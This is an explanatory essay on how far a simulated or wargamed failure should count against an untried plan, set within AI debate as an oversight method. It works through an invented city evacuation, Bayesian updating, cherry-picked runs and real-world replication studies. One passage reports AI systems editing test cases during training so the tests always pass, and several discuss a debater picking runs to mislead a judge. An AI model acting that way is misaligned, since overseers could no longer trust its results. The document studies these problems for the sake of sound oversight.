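# Simulators and wargames as evidence that an untried plan would fail

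## Why judge a plan by simulation instead of trying it?

People use simulators, digital twins and wargames to find out how a plan might go without carrying it out. A simulator is a program that computes how a modelled part of the world would behave under given conditions. A digital twin is a simulator of one particular real system, such as a single jet engine, and its operators keep it up to date with data from that system. In a wargame, people make decisions for opposing sides, and rules or referees settle the results. Planners use these tools to improve their plans, but a critic can also use them to argue against a plan, by producing a run in which the plan misses its stated goal. This simulated failure may be a fair warning, or it may be a false alarm, meaning that the plan would work in reality. Whoever decides on the plan needs a way to tell which it is, often without being an expert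 on either the plan or the simulator.

A plan that can be tried cheaply and harmlessly seldom needs a simulation. A bakery that wonders whether to open on Sundays can open for a few Sundays. But a government can't flood a valley to see whether a reservoir would help without building the reservoir. Other plans, like the rescue of a particular crew from a particular wreck, face their real conditions only once. For still others, a trial would take too long or put people at risk. *Exiting the Simulation* (Chakra, 2022), a survey of simulation for self-driving cars, cites an estimate that such cars would need to cover hundreds of millions of miles, and under some scenarios hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety by driving alone. Many of the situations most worth testing would also put real pedestrians in danger.

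Military plans are also hard to test because the result depends on an opponent. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says in its report on the Department of Defense, *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023), that exercises with real troops and equipment come closest to the conditions of combat. But the enemy in an exercise is usually played by a colleague. Some harms are also so large that it would be a mistake to wait for evidence of them before acting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) makes this point about harms from AI that could significantly damage humanity, since developers can't let these happen and then choose a remedy.

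### Debate, and why its judge wants something to check

Debate is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than they do. As originally proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), both systems see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss. When the question is whether to adopt a plan, one system, the planner, defends it, and the other, the critic, argues that it would fail.

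Debate relies on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question to be tested in each setting. In their example, two debaters argue about where the judge should go on holiday. The first proposes Alaska and the second proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of objections until they reach a statement the judge can assess, without listing every consideration about either place. If both debate well, the end of that line is evidence about all the lines they left out. Shah and colleagues give the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check it all, but a person can quickly assess a few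 lines that a second AI system has identified as flawed.

This depends on the argument ending in something the judge can check. If it ends in the critic's assurance that any expert would agree, the judge has only the critic's word. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that, on programming and logic problems, debate helped where the AI judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to verify, and had no effect where the judge only summarised it as testimony. In the pairings where debate had no effect, the critic was also no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, so the two causes are hard to separate. People may be better than AI models at checking objections, since *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports gains for human judges and mixed results for AI ones.

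*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) adds a protocol to the theory that matters for simulations in particular. The first debater splits a claim into sub-claims. The second may pursue one sub-claim or show that the whole case is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers in a field are correct and support it. A debater who asserts that two thirds of them do, when no majority does, must be wrong about at least a quarter of the papers she counts on her side, and a few random checks will probably expose her. If she asserts that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one bad paper overturns it, and her opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under this protocol she loses because her case depends on so small a margin.

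### A failing test and a simulated failure

In programming, a failing test is the kind of evidence a judge would like. Someone picks an input, states what the output should be, and runs the program, which produces something else. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) gave AI models a programming problem and a subtly incorrect solution, and asked them to write a script that prints an input on which the solution fails. A judge doesn't need to follow the reasoning that led to such a test, because the test runs the disputed program itself.

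Tests can mislead too. When models searched for inputs that would make a flawed program fail, without a correct solution to compare against, they often submitted inputs that the program handled correctly. Li and colleagues mention AI systems that edited test cases during training so that the tests would always pass. But these faults are confined to a few places (the test's input, its expected output or the code that compares the two), and rerunning or reading the test usually reveals them.

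A simulation runs a model of the plan inside a model of its surroundings, such as the roads, the weather and the people. A simulated failure looks much like a real one from the outside, with an input, a run and a bad result. But either the plan or the model may be at fault, and you can't tell which from the run alone.

Irving and colleagues describe how a judge could use debate to check a simulation far too long to follow. One debater gives the simulated state at the halfway point and at the end. The other says which half contains the error, and the first then gives the midpoint of that half. They keep halving until they disagree about a single step, which the judge works out directly. A day simulated minute by minute has 1,440 steps, so eleven halvings are enough. The procedure works only when the simulation is deterministic, meaning that the same start always gives the same end. If each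 step involves chance, a dishonest debater can choose the chance events so that every step looks plausible but the final result is very improbable. Fixing the random numbers in advance solves this in theory, but Irving and colleagues doubt that realistic AI systems could learn to play the resulting game, especially if the simulated world is chaotic.

The larger limit, with or without randomness in the simulation, is that checking a step this way tells a judge only that the program computed what its makers intended. All 1,440 steps could pass, and the real roads could still behave differently.

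### What goes in and what comes out

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking that the program correctly computes the model it is meant to compute, while validation means checking the model's results against observations of the real system. Both matter, but validation is harder for a plan that nobody can try, because nobody can observe how the plan would turn out. The evidence has to come from related situations, such as earlier storms or ordinary traffic.

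A simulator takes in a starting state, rules for how that state changes, and settings the user can vary. It outputs the state at later times, mostly as numbers. GAO cites US defence definitions of a model as a physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of a system, and of a simulation as a method for implementing a model over time. A user can change one setting and run the program again, as often as the computing budget allows.

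With a digital twin, information also flows both ways between the program and the real system. Data from the real system update the model, and the model's predictions inform decisions that change the real system, such as when to service an engine. *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), a chapter by a committee of the US National Academies, treats this two-way flow as central to the definition. The flow is less helpful for judging a plan without precedent. The committee warns that a physical system may enter states far from the scenarios its modellers envisioned when they first verified the twin. For example, a twin of a city's traffic may have ten years of rush-hour data but none from an evacuation.

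A wargame starts with a scenario, rules and players, and produces the players' decisions and their consequences. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) puts those decisions at the centre. Adjudication, the procedure that determines what each move achieves, may rely on dice, a computer model, an umpire's judgement or a mixture. Unlike a program running alone, a wargame has a live opponent who looks for weaknesses in the plan. But players choose differently when they meet the same situation twice, so nobody can repeat a game exactly.

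The fidelity of a simulator or wargame is how closely it matches reality in the respects that matter to the question asked. A traffic model that reproduces every lamp post has poor fidelity for an evacuation if its cars never queue, and a crude model that treats traffic as flow through pipes might do better. The National Academies similarly ask that a digital twin be "fit for purpose", with its level of detail chosen for the decision at hand. The reality gap is the difference between what a simulator shows and what happens in the world. Much of Chakra's survey covers ways to narrow this gap for self-driving cars, where engineers can at least compare the simulation with a real car on a road afterwards.

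### An invented evacuation

In an invented example, a planner proposes to evacuate a hurricane-prone coastal city of 300,000 people within 24 hours of the order by reversing the inbound lanes of its motorways. Traffic engineers call this contraflow, and several American states plan for it. It roughly doubles the number of lanes open to people leaving, according to *Contraflow Lanes*, a guidance page from the Texas transport department (TxDOT).

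The city can't rehearse the evacuation with its whole population. A full drill would take up a day or more of everyone's time, would cause crashes and would still lack the storm. The police could usefully time how fast they close the inbound ramps on a quiet Sunday, but planners would learn little from that about 300,000 people leaving at once. So planners simulate, as North Carolina did for its plan to reverse lanes on Interstate 40 and speed evacuation from the coast around New Hanover County. NCDOT's *I-40 Lane Reversal Traffic Analysis* uses detailed traffic models to compare several measures of how the road network would perform.

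In the debate over the invented plan, the critic shows a traffic simulation in which 60,000 people are still on the road at hour 24. The plan needs an average of 12,500 people an hour to get out, but the simulated roads carry only 10,000. A judge can understand that result without knowing any traffic engineering, which makes it persuasive. But the critic could be wrong, and how far the result should move the judge depends on how often the same simulator would predict failure for a plan that would work.

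The program may have a bug. Suppose it removes a car from its count only when the car reaches the far end of the motorway. It then keeps counting families who turned off early to stay with relatives inland, so some of the 60,000 are no longer on the road. This is a failure of verification, and debaters can track it down. The planner points to one car at one minute, and the judge sees that the car has left the motorway but the program still counts it.

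Or the program may be sound but one of its inputs wrong. Suppose the critic assumed two people per car. Then 300,000 people need 150,000 cars, and the simulated roads got 120,000 of them out by hour 24. If people really travel 2.5 to a car, they need only 120,000 cars, and the city empties on time on the same roads. By the standard that Li and colleagues apply to arguments, a case that depends on a difference of half a person per car is weak. This counts against the critic but does little for the planner, whose case depends on the same number.

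An unmodelled factor is something that affects the real outcome but is missing from the simulator. For example, many residents might leave the day before the evacuation order, once the forecast turns bad, but a program that starts everybody at hour zero can't represent them. A modeller may also leave out or guess at how drivers respond to reversed lanes. Earlier literature assumed that discomfort and unfamiliarity would keep drivers off these lanes, but Abi Aad, in *Evaluating Responses to Contraflow for Hurricane Evacuation*, found that evacuees were willing to use them if they offered any relief from congestion. A simulator that follows the older assumption will put too few cars in the reversed lanes and make the queue too long. A simulator can also be too optimistic. Where the reversed lanes were the only option on the main route, evacuees were willing to take detours to avoid them, and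 a simulator without those detours may miss trouble on the side roads.

Finally, even if the program is correct and the inputs are fair, the critic may have picked which run to show. Many traffic simulators draw random numbers for when each household leaves or where a car breaks down, so the same plan does better in some runs than in others. If the plan failed in four of 500 runs, a critic who shows the judge one of those four has shown nothing false. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that debaters who make only correct claims still choose which ones to present, how to frame them and in what order. They worry about what a debater can get past a judge whose verdict stays correct, but the same freedom can help a critic who wants the verdict to be wrong. Checking the one run won't reveal that the critic selected it, so the judge has to ask how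 the plan did in the other 499.

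## How much should one simulated failure change a judge's mind?

A critic who shows the judge one of the four bad runs out of 500 has shown that the plan could fail, but a hurried judge might conclude more than that. "The plan fails" can also mean that it probably would fail, or that it fails under every plausible setting, and each of these claims needs different evidence. It's easy to prove that a plan could fail and then argue as if it always would.

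### What the critic is claiming

The critic needs only one run to show that the evacuation could fail, as long as its settings might really occur and the simulator correctly predicts what would follow. A run in which half the city's cars break down at once doesn't count, even if the simulator gets the consequences right. But nearly every plan could fail somehow, so this possibility is a weak reason to reject the plan unless the failure would be so terrible that even a small chance of it is unacceptable.

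The critic needs a fair sample of runs to show that the evacuation would probably fail. Someone must first estimate how likely each setting is, such as the number of people per car or the share of residents who leave early. A program then draws settings at random with those probabilities and counts the failures. With 100 runs, the failure rate is usually within ten percentage points of the rate that endless runs would give, and with 400 runs it is usually within five. Four failures in 500 runs drawn this way would be evidence that the plan works.

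A single successful run refutes the claim that the plan fails under every plausible setting. Random runs are a poor way to support that claim. If the plan worked in one setting out of ten, 30 random runs would still all fail about 4% of the time. The critic does better to test the plan under the most favorable plausible settings, with full cars, prompt departures and no crashes. If the plan fails even then, and no harsher setting could help it, it fails under all plausible settings. The invented evacuation succeeds if people travel 2.5 to a car, so a planner who persuades the judge that 2.5 is plausible has refuted the claim that the plan always fails. It may still be true that the plan would probably fail.

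Even if a plan fails at every setting tried in a simulator, it takes a further argument to show that the real plan would fail. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (Parashar, Garg and colleagues, 2024) identifies the conditions under which a simulated robot fails with no disturbance, and those under which it fails at every level of disturbance tried. It treats the real robot's failures as a separate set that overlaps with these but does not match them. In the paper's two test cases, a predictor that used simulation alone found real failures with an accuracy of 11% and 36%, compared with 89% and 100% when it also used a limited number of real trials.

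### From the run to the plan

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, supplies that argument. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

odds of failure after the run = odds of failure before the run × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence is if the plan would fail than if it would work.

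Suppose the judge gives the evacuation a 20% chance of failing before seeing any run, perhaps because about one in five comparable plans went wrong. The odds of failure are then 1 to 4. Suppose also that a run of this simulator ends in failure 80% of the time if the plan would really fail and 10% of the time if it would succeed. The ratio of these rates is 8, so one simulated failure multiplies the odds by 8, raising them to 8 to 4, or a probability of about 67%.

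In a group of 100 such plans, each simulated once, 20 are bad and 80 are good. Sixteen of the bad plans and 8 of the good ones fail in simulation. So of the 24 simulated failures, 16 are correct warnings and 8 are false alarms.

The false alarm rate matters more here than the simulator's ability to catch bad plans. If the simulator caught every bad plan, the ratio would rise only from 8 to 10, and the judge's probability to 0.71. If only 1% of good plans failed in simulation, the ratio would be 80 and the probability 0.95, while at 40% they would be 2 and 0.33. A judge who can ask only one question about the simulator should therefore ask how often it fails plans that work. The 10% false alarm rate used here is invented, but engineers can sometimes measure such a rate by comparing simulated failures with real ones.

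The answer also depends on how likely the judge thought failure was before the run. After the same run, a judge who began at 0.02 should end at about 0.14, and one who began at 0.5 should end at about 0.89. Two judges can therefore reasonably disagree about the plan even if they agree on everything about the simulator.

A successful run is also evidence, and a critic that doesn't report it is hiding valuable information. Success is 20% likely if the plan is bad and 90% likely if it is good, so a successful run should lower the judge's probability that the plan is bad from 0.2 to about 0.05 (the odds are multiplied by 2/9).

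### A run that the critic picked

The figure of 0.67 holds only if the critic made one run and would have shown it to the judge whatever the result. If the critic instead tries 30 independent settings and reports only the worst, a single failure is enough to count against the plan. A good plan survives any one run with probability 0.9, so it survives all 30 with probability 0.9^30, or about 0.04. The critic will therefore find a failure about 96% of the time when the plan is good, and practically always when it is bad. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.04, and a judge who knows what the critic did should raise the probability that the plan is bad only from 0.2 to about 0.21.

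The effect sets in well before 30 tries:

| Settings tried | Chance of at least one failure if the plan is good | Likelihood ratio | Judge's probability that the plan would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 5.1 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 2.4 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 0.28 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.21 |

The judge needs to see the whole record. A good plan should fail about 3 of the 30 runs and a bad one about 24. If the runs are independent, each failure multiplies the odds that the plan is bad by 8 and each success multiplies them by 2/9, so a total of 12 or fewer failures favors the plan and 13 or more count against it. A judge who learns that the plan failed 12 of 30 runs should therefore think better of it than before and put its probability of failure at about 0.03. A judge shown only the 12 failures, without the 18 successes, would wrongly conclude that the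 plan was almost certain to fail.

In a debate the planner can fill in what the critic leaves out, if there is time. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analysed a simplified debate in which neither side lies. The debaters take turns revealing one true feature of the world, and the judge updates on each feature without asking why a debater chose it. If each debater has at least as many turns as there are features that determine the answer, the debate leads to the truth, because either debater can reveal them all. With fewer turns, the judge can end up far from the truth. A planner who has time to describe only five of the 27 successful runs has too few turns. It would help if the planner could state the total and the judge could then rerun a few entries from the log.

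But there may be no complete log if the critic ran the simulator in private. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who publicly commits to one experiment, can then run more in private, and discloses whichever results it likes. If the receiver is uncertain enough about how many more the sender can run, and the sender could gain by being selective, the sender always does worse than one who could commit to running only the announced experiment.

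In the evacuation example, suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that the critic made a single run and that it reported the worst of 30. The simulated failure then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 and raises the judge's probability that the plan would fail only to 0.30. If the judge knew the critic had made a single run, that probability would be 0.67. A critic who makes only one run therefore has good reason to register its settings beforehand or to let the planner choose the random numbers.

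### Why more runs stop helping

Runs of the same program share its bugs and assumptions, and no number of runs averages these away. So even if one failing run multiplies the odds by 8, the judge shouldn't multiply by 8 again for each further failure. Doing so would give a ratio of 64 after two failures and 512 after three, and an honest critic could soon make the judge almost certain without addressing the shared errors.

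Suppose there is a 5% chance that the simulator has a defect that makes every run fail, whatever the plan. A good plan then has at least a 5% chance of failing every run. Since a bad plan's chance is at most 100%, failure in every run can be at most 20 times as likely for a bad plan as for a good one. A judge who starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the plan is bad can therefore go no higher than 5 to 1, a probability of about 0.83, however many runs fail. To reach 0.95, the judge would need a ratio of 76 instead of 20, which requires the chance of such a defect to be below about 1.3%. The critic can establish that only by checking the program and its inputs.

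Even 0.83 is too high, because it assumes that a bad plan fails every run. In the example, a bad plan succeeds in one run out of five when the simulator is sound. With that figure, two failures out of two raise the judge's probability that the plan is bad to about 0.73, but further failures lower it and weaken the critic's case. Ten out of ten justify only about 0.43, and 30 out of 30 bring the probability back to about 0.20. A sound simulator would hardly ever produce 30 straight failures even for a bad plan, so the streak is mostly evidence that the simulator is defective.

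*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) calculates the same effect for witnesses at a police line-up. It uses experimental findings that a witness picks out a guilty suspect about 52% of the time, and estimates that a witness picks out an innocent one about 13% of the time. It also assumes that a few line-ups are so biased that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the suspect is initially 50% likely to be guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise that probability to 95%. If only one in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are still weaker evidence of guilt than three. Gunn and colleagues see the same principle in a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a court acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to condemn.

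A few successful runs among the failures would therefore help the critic, because they rule out a simulator defect that makes every run fail. A subtler defect could remain: if the modellers put too few people in each car, a good plan might fail 24 runs out of 30, just as a bad one would. The chance of that mistake then limits how much the failures should change a judge's mind.

How likely is a serious shared mistake? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the point that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

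P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can go wrong into a bad theory, a bad model and a bad calculation. For calculations alone, they cite studies that imply dose errors in 1–2% of drug administrations in hospitals, and audits that found errors in around 88% of working spreadsheets. Neither figure is about traffic simulators, and many spreadsheet errors are harmless, but a 5% chance of a serious defect doesn't look pessimistic by comparison. Ord and colleagues wrote mainly about catastrophes with tiny calculated probabilities, where the chance that the argument is flawed can be far larger than the calculated probability. They note that the same doubt also lowers extremely high probabilities.

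Their formula gives the ceiling of 0.83 again, but only if the judge also updates the chance of a defect. Take 100 plans, 20 of them bad, and suppose that a bad plan fails every run. All 20 bad plans then fail every run, and so do 4 of the 80 good ones, because they were run on a defective simulator. One of the 20 bad plans was also run on a defective simulator, so 5 of these 24 cases involve a defect, about 21%, up from 5% before the runs. The plan is certainly bad if the simulator is sound, but the probability that it is bad stays at 0.2 if the simulator is defective, because the runs then carry no information. Weighting these two probabilities, 1 and 0.2, by 79% and 21% gives 0.83.

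### Blaming the plan or the model

The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem described the underlying difficulty in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. Newton had supposed that light consists of small projectiles. Together with several assumptions about how matter attracts and repels them, this implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault measured the two speeds and found that light is slower in water. Many people concluded that the projectile theory was false, but Duhem replied that the experiment showed only that at least one assumption in the whole group was false, not which one.

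A failed run puts the judge in the same position. If the plan works and the simulator is faithful, the simulated city should be empty by hour 24. It isn't, so at least one of those assumptions is false. The critic trusts the simulator and concludes that the plan is bad, but the planner can defend the plan by rejecting the simulator. Foucault at least measured real light, whereas the judge has no measurement of the real evacuation to check either claim against.

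Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out what is wrong from symptoms of the whole body. A watchmaker can take the watch apart and test each wheel. Debaters can partly do the same with a simulator, by changing only the number of people per car, or by following one car for one minute. If the failure disappears when they change one doubtful number slightly, it is natural to suspect that number. But they can't inspect an unmodelled factor this way, because it isn't in the program.

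By Bayes' rule, the judge should attribute the failures mostly to whichever they doubted more at the start, the plan or the simulator. After the unbroken failures above, the judge gives a probability of 0.83 to a bad plan and 0.21 to a defective simulator (they add up to more than 1 because both can be true). If the judge had started with a probability of 0.05 that the plan was bad and 0.3 that the simulator was defective, the same runs would have raised those probabilities to 0.15 and 0.90.

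The philosopher Deborah Mayo objects that this kind of Bayesian reconstruction doesn't show which hypothesis deserves the blame. The example tends to support her, since the verdict switched without any new evidence about the roads or the program. A judge who wants a better verdict needs better starting numbers, usually from testing the parts separately. For instance, the police could count the people in cars leaving ahead of a smaller storm. The Bayesian calculation is still useful for deciding which of these tests is worth doing.

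### How wrong is the simulator?

A simulator that is either sound or defective is a simplification. Every real one is somewhat wrong, and statisticians have a way to write down by how much. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, dealt with calibration, the practice of adjusting a simulator's unknown settings until its output fits observations. The core of their model is

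z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here z is a measurement of the real system, and η(x, θ) is the simulator's output under conditions x, such as the time of day, with settings θ that need calibrating, such as the gap drivers leave between cars. The measurement noise is ε. The model discrepancy, δ(x), is the difference between reality and the simulator's output at its best settings. Kennedy and O'Hagan used data from a release of radiation at Tomsk to show how to estimate the discrepancy and correct predictions for it.

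The simulated roads in the invented evacuation carry 2,500 fewer people an hour than the plan needs. The critic is wrong if the real roads carry at least 2,500 more people an hour than the simulated ones. Suppose the judge expects the simulator's errors to follow a bell curve centred on zero. If their standard deviation is 1,000 people an hour, the chance that the real roads carry enough is under 1%. If it is 2,500, the chance is 16%, and if it is 5,000, the chance is 31%. The judge can therefore conclude little from the simulated shortfall without knowing how large the simulator's errors tend to be.

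Leaving δ out of the equation means assuming it is zero. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, found that this can make both the estimated settings and the predictions biased and over-confident. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, a talk that draws on this work, gives the numbers for their simple example. A machine turns effort into work, and its simulator multiplies the effort by a fixed efficiency, whose true value is 0.65. The simulator leaves out friction, which costs the real machine a larger share of its work as the effort rises. When O'Hagan fitted the simulator to 11 measurements at high effort, he got an efficiency of 0.533, give or take 0.023. With 91 measurements he got 0.528, give or take 0.007. The extra data narrowed the margin without bringing the estimate closer to the true value, which went from about five margins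 away to about seventeen.

However, the fitted efficiency depends on which measurements the analyst uses, which is a warning sign. With unlimited data, it settles at 0.605 if all the measurements come from low efforts and at 0.529 if they all come from high ones. Efficiency is supposed to be a fixed property of the machine, so the two values should match. *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023) mentions incompatible estimates of this kind as a symptom of a simulator that is wrong in some way, and it calls having such a simulator the most common situation. A judge who knows no traffic engineering can check for the symptom by asking whether the driver settings that fit weekday mornings also fit holiday weekends.

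Putting the discrepancy δ back in solves only part of the problem. O'Hagan first let δ be any smooth curve, with no preference for positive or negative values. Predictions within the range of the measurements were then good, and improved with more data. The estimated efficiency still missed the true value, though its margins of error better reflected the uncertainty. Any efficiency can fit the data when paired with a suitable discrepancy curve, so the data can't separate the two. More data didn't improve predictions outside the range of the measurements. The analysis needed real knowledge about the error, for example that friction causes no loss at zero effort and a growing loss as effort increases. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan likewise recovered the true values only with realistic assumptions about the discrepancy.

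Statisticians are still working on discrepancy, which *Prediction Uncertainty Controlled Computer Model Calibration* (2026) calls a central challenge. The paper describes a calibration program trained on simulator outputs with artificial errors of many shapes added, so that it learns to work around them. This should help with real errors that resemble the artificial ones, but perhaps not with errors nobody imagined.

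An untried plan nearly always lies outside the range of the data used to fit the model, as the evacuation does for a traffic model fitted to rush hours. A critic who relies on such a model should be able to say how evacuees differ from commuters and how that would change the result. The shortfall of 2,500 people an hour could disappear if families fill their cars, or it could grow if many of them tow boats and trailers.

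## How often do failures found in simulation happen in reality?

If engineers can risk crashing a machine, they can answer this question directly by running the same test in simulation and with the real machine, then comparing the results. Few publish the comparison in a form that a judge could use. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of how simulated driving differs from real driving. Only eight reported how often the system passed its tests or disengaged (handed back control), and 26 reported collision rates. Comparisons of camera images, speeds or paths were more common, but they can be poor guides to whether a simulated failure would also happen in reality. A more realistic image may not change how the car drives, and a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure if the car brakes at the last moment.

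Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to run each test both in simulation and in reality, and to publish four counts: passes in both, failures in both, false alarms, and cases of false confidence, in which the system passes in simulation but fails in reality. A judge can use these counts to work out the false alarm rate, which mattered most in the calculation for the invented evacuation. A judge who has only some of the counts can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

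### A hesitating pedestrian

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) re-ran simulated failures on a test track in Concord, California. They used a Lincoln car running Apollo, an open-source self-driving program that also drove the simulated car around a detailed virtual copy of the track. In every test the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian stepped out, hesitated and walked on. The tests differed in when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so a pedestrian directly in front of the car at that distance would be centred 0.4 metres from the bumper.

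About 2% of the 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. The team chose seven tests for the track, where a motorised platform pulled a dummy across the road. Setting up took eight people half a day, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes, so the team did only 23 runs.

| Result in simulation | Tests | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2 | 8 | 5 | 24% to 91% |
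| Passed, but close to failing tests | 3 | 10 | 1 | under 1% to 45% |
| Passed comfortably | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0% to 52% |

The ranges are standard 95% intervals, which treat every run as independent, and they are very wide. Five unsafe runs out of eight is consistent with simulated failures recurring on the track anywhere from about 25% to 90% of the time. Still, the simulation was informative. Six of the 23 track runs were unsafe, and five of those six were runs of tests that had failed in simulation. If simulated results were unrelated to real ones, a split at least that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time.

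The runs weren't really independent, so even these wide ranges are too narrow. The eight runs were four repeats each of two tests, with the same car, dummy and junction. Both tests produced at least one unsafe run and at least one safe one. Repeating a test shows how much its results vary, but little about the other simulated failures. For judging simulated failures in general, the effective sample size is closer to two than to eight.

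Results also varied a lot between repeats. In one run of the first failing test the car hit the dummy, and in another it stayed more than six metres away. One run of the second failing test was unsafe by only six centimetres, so a slightly more lenient rule would have made the count four out of eight. The one unsafe run among the tests that had passed was a near miss in which the car came within 1.94 metres, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

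Some of the mismatch came from the track rather than the simulator. The platform couldn't start automatically at the right moment, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. GPS errors could shift the car's starting position, and Apollo ran on a different computer in the car than in the simulation. To separate these problems from the simulator's own errors, Fremont and colleagues measured the actual conditions in several track runs and simulated each set five times. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator mishandled a slight uphill slope. The five repeats also differed, although their inputs were identical. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or the connection between the two programs.

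The team also replayed the recordings to see why the car had behaved unsafely. In the collision, Apollo appears to have failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another unsafe run of the same test, it seems to have wavered between giving way and overtaking. A failure found in simulation can therefore happen in reality for more than one reason. This matters if the critic claims to know why a plan fails, or if the planner offers to fix it. Better detection might have prevented the collision but not the wavering.

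### Faults in a rescue drone

Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, tested a search-and-rescue drone's software for failures that occur when the drone changes flight mode, for example when a human pilot takes over during take-off. Their program, SaFUZZ, varied the timing of mode-change commands, the wind and the GPS signal quality over 11,160 simulated flights. Of these, 77 ended in failure, which the researchers reduced to 11 distinct faults.

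The first author and the system's lead software architect then examined the logs. They rejected three of the faults because the test's own pass/fail rules were wrong. For instance, the autopilot treats one hovering mode as another, and the test had counted that as an error. The team tried to reproduce six of the remaining eight faults on a real six-rotor drone, using the same software and autopilot version as in the simulation, and four recurred. The drone ignored a command to land while hovering, and during take-off it ignored both a request for manual control and a command to return. In the most dangerous case, it switched rapidly between landing and flying its programmed route, and the pilot had to step in to prevent a crash.

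Both faults that didn't recur in real flight involved a geofence, a virtual boundary that triggers a preset response when the drone crosses it. In simulation, the drone crossed the boundary and then ignored the pilot's request for manual control, but in the air it behaved as intended. Chambers and colleagues suspect that the simulator represents geofences poorly.

Four of the six simulated faults recurred in reality, which gives a plausible range of about 22% to 96% for the true rate, again treating the cases as independent. All three faults without a geofence recurred, but only one of the three with a geofence did (the rapid switching, which began after the simulated drone crossed the boundary). A judge should therefore ask whether a new simulated failure of this drone involves a geofence before applying the two-thirds rate to it. Six cases are too few to be sure, but they suggest that a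 simulator's errors may cluster in the parts its makers modelled badly.

The architect, who had worked on the system for eight years, inspected the logs and also accepted as real the two faults that didn't recur. A judge who knows less about the system is unlikely to do better by reading the same logs.

A planner also can't dismiss a simulated failure just because nobody has seen it happen, since a long record of uneventful flights is good evidence that a fault is rare but weaker evidence that it doesn't exist. Over 18 months of ordinary development, with thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights, the drone's developers found only one of the faults that SaFUZZ had identified. The others occurred only after an unusual command at an unusual moment.

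In both studies, the researchers ran real-world tests only of the simulated failures they could repeat safely and conveniently. Chambers and colleagues didn't fly one fault because the landing might have caused a crash, and left out another because they couldn't control the GPS conditions outdoors. Fremont and colleagues didn't test a group of failures in which the pedestrian set off late, because the track equipment couldn't easily reproduce them. Plans that are too dangerous or too costly to try would be left out of real-world tests for the same reasons, so these recurrence rates may not apply to them.

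Running the real control software inside the simulator probably also helped both teams. They simulated only the machine's body and its surroundings. In that respect, their tests resemble a failing test of a computer program. A simulated evacuation has no real component, since the drivers and the roads are both simulated.

### When most simulated failures come true

The figures of five out of eight and four out of six measure how often a plan that fails in simulation also fails in reality. The false alarm rate is how often a plan that would work in reality fails in simulation. A simulator can do well on the first measure and still have a high false alarm rate.

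*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) has enough data to show how often failures found in simulation also happened in reality. The researchers used a one-sixteenth-scale self-driving car on an 11-metre track, and a simulated copy of both. Three published neural network designs steered the cars using camera images. The researchers distorted these images with 19 effects, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, at five levels of severity. They tested each of the 285 combinations of network, effect and severity for one lap in simulation and one in reality. A lap counts here as a failure if the car left the road, even if it recovered.

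| | Real car failed | Real car succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car failed | 181 | 18 |
| Simulated car succeeded | 25 | 61 |

Of the 199 simulated failures, 181 (91%) also happened in reality. For comparison, the real car failed in 206 of the 285 settings, so a program that predicted failure at random would have been right in 72% of those predictions. These counts are approximate because they combine separate totals from the paper, which differ by two on the number of simulated successes.

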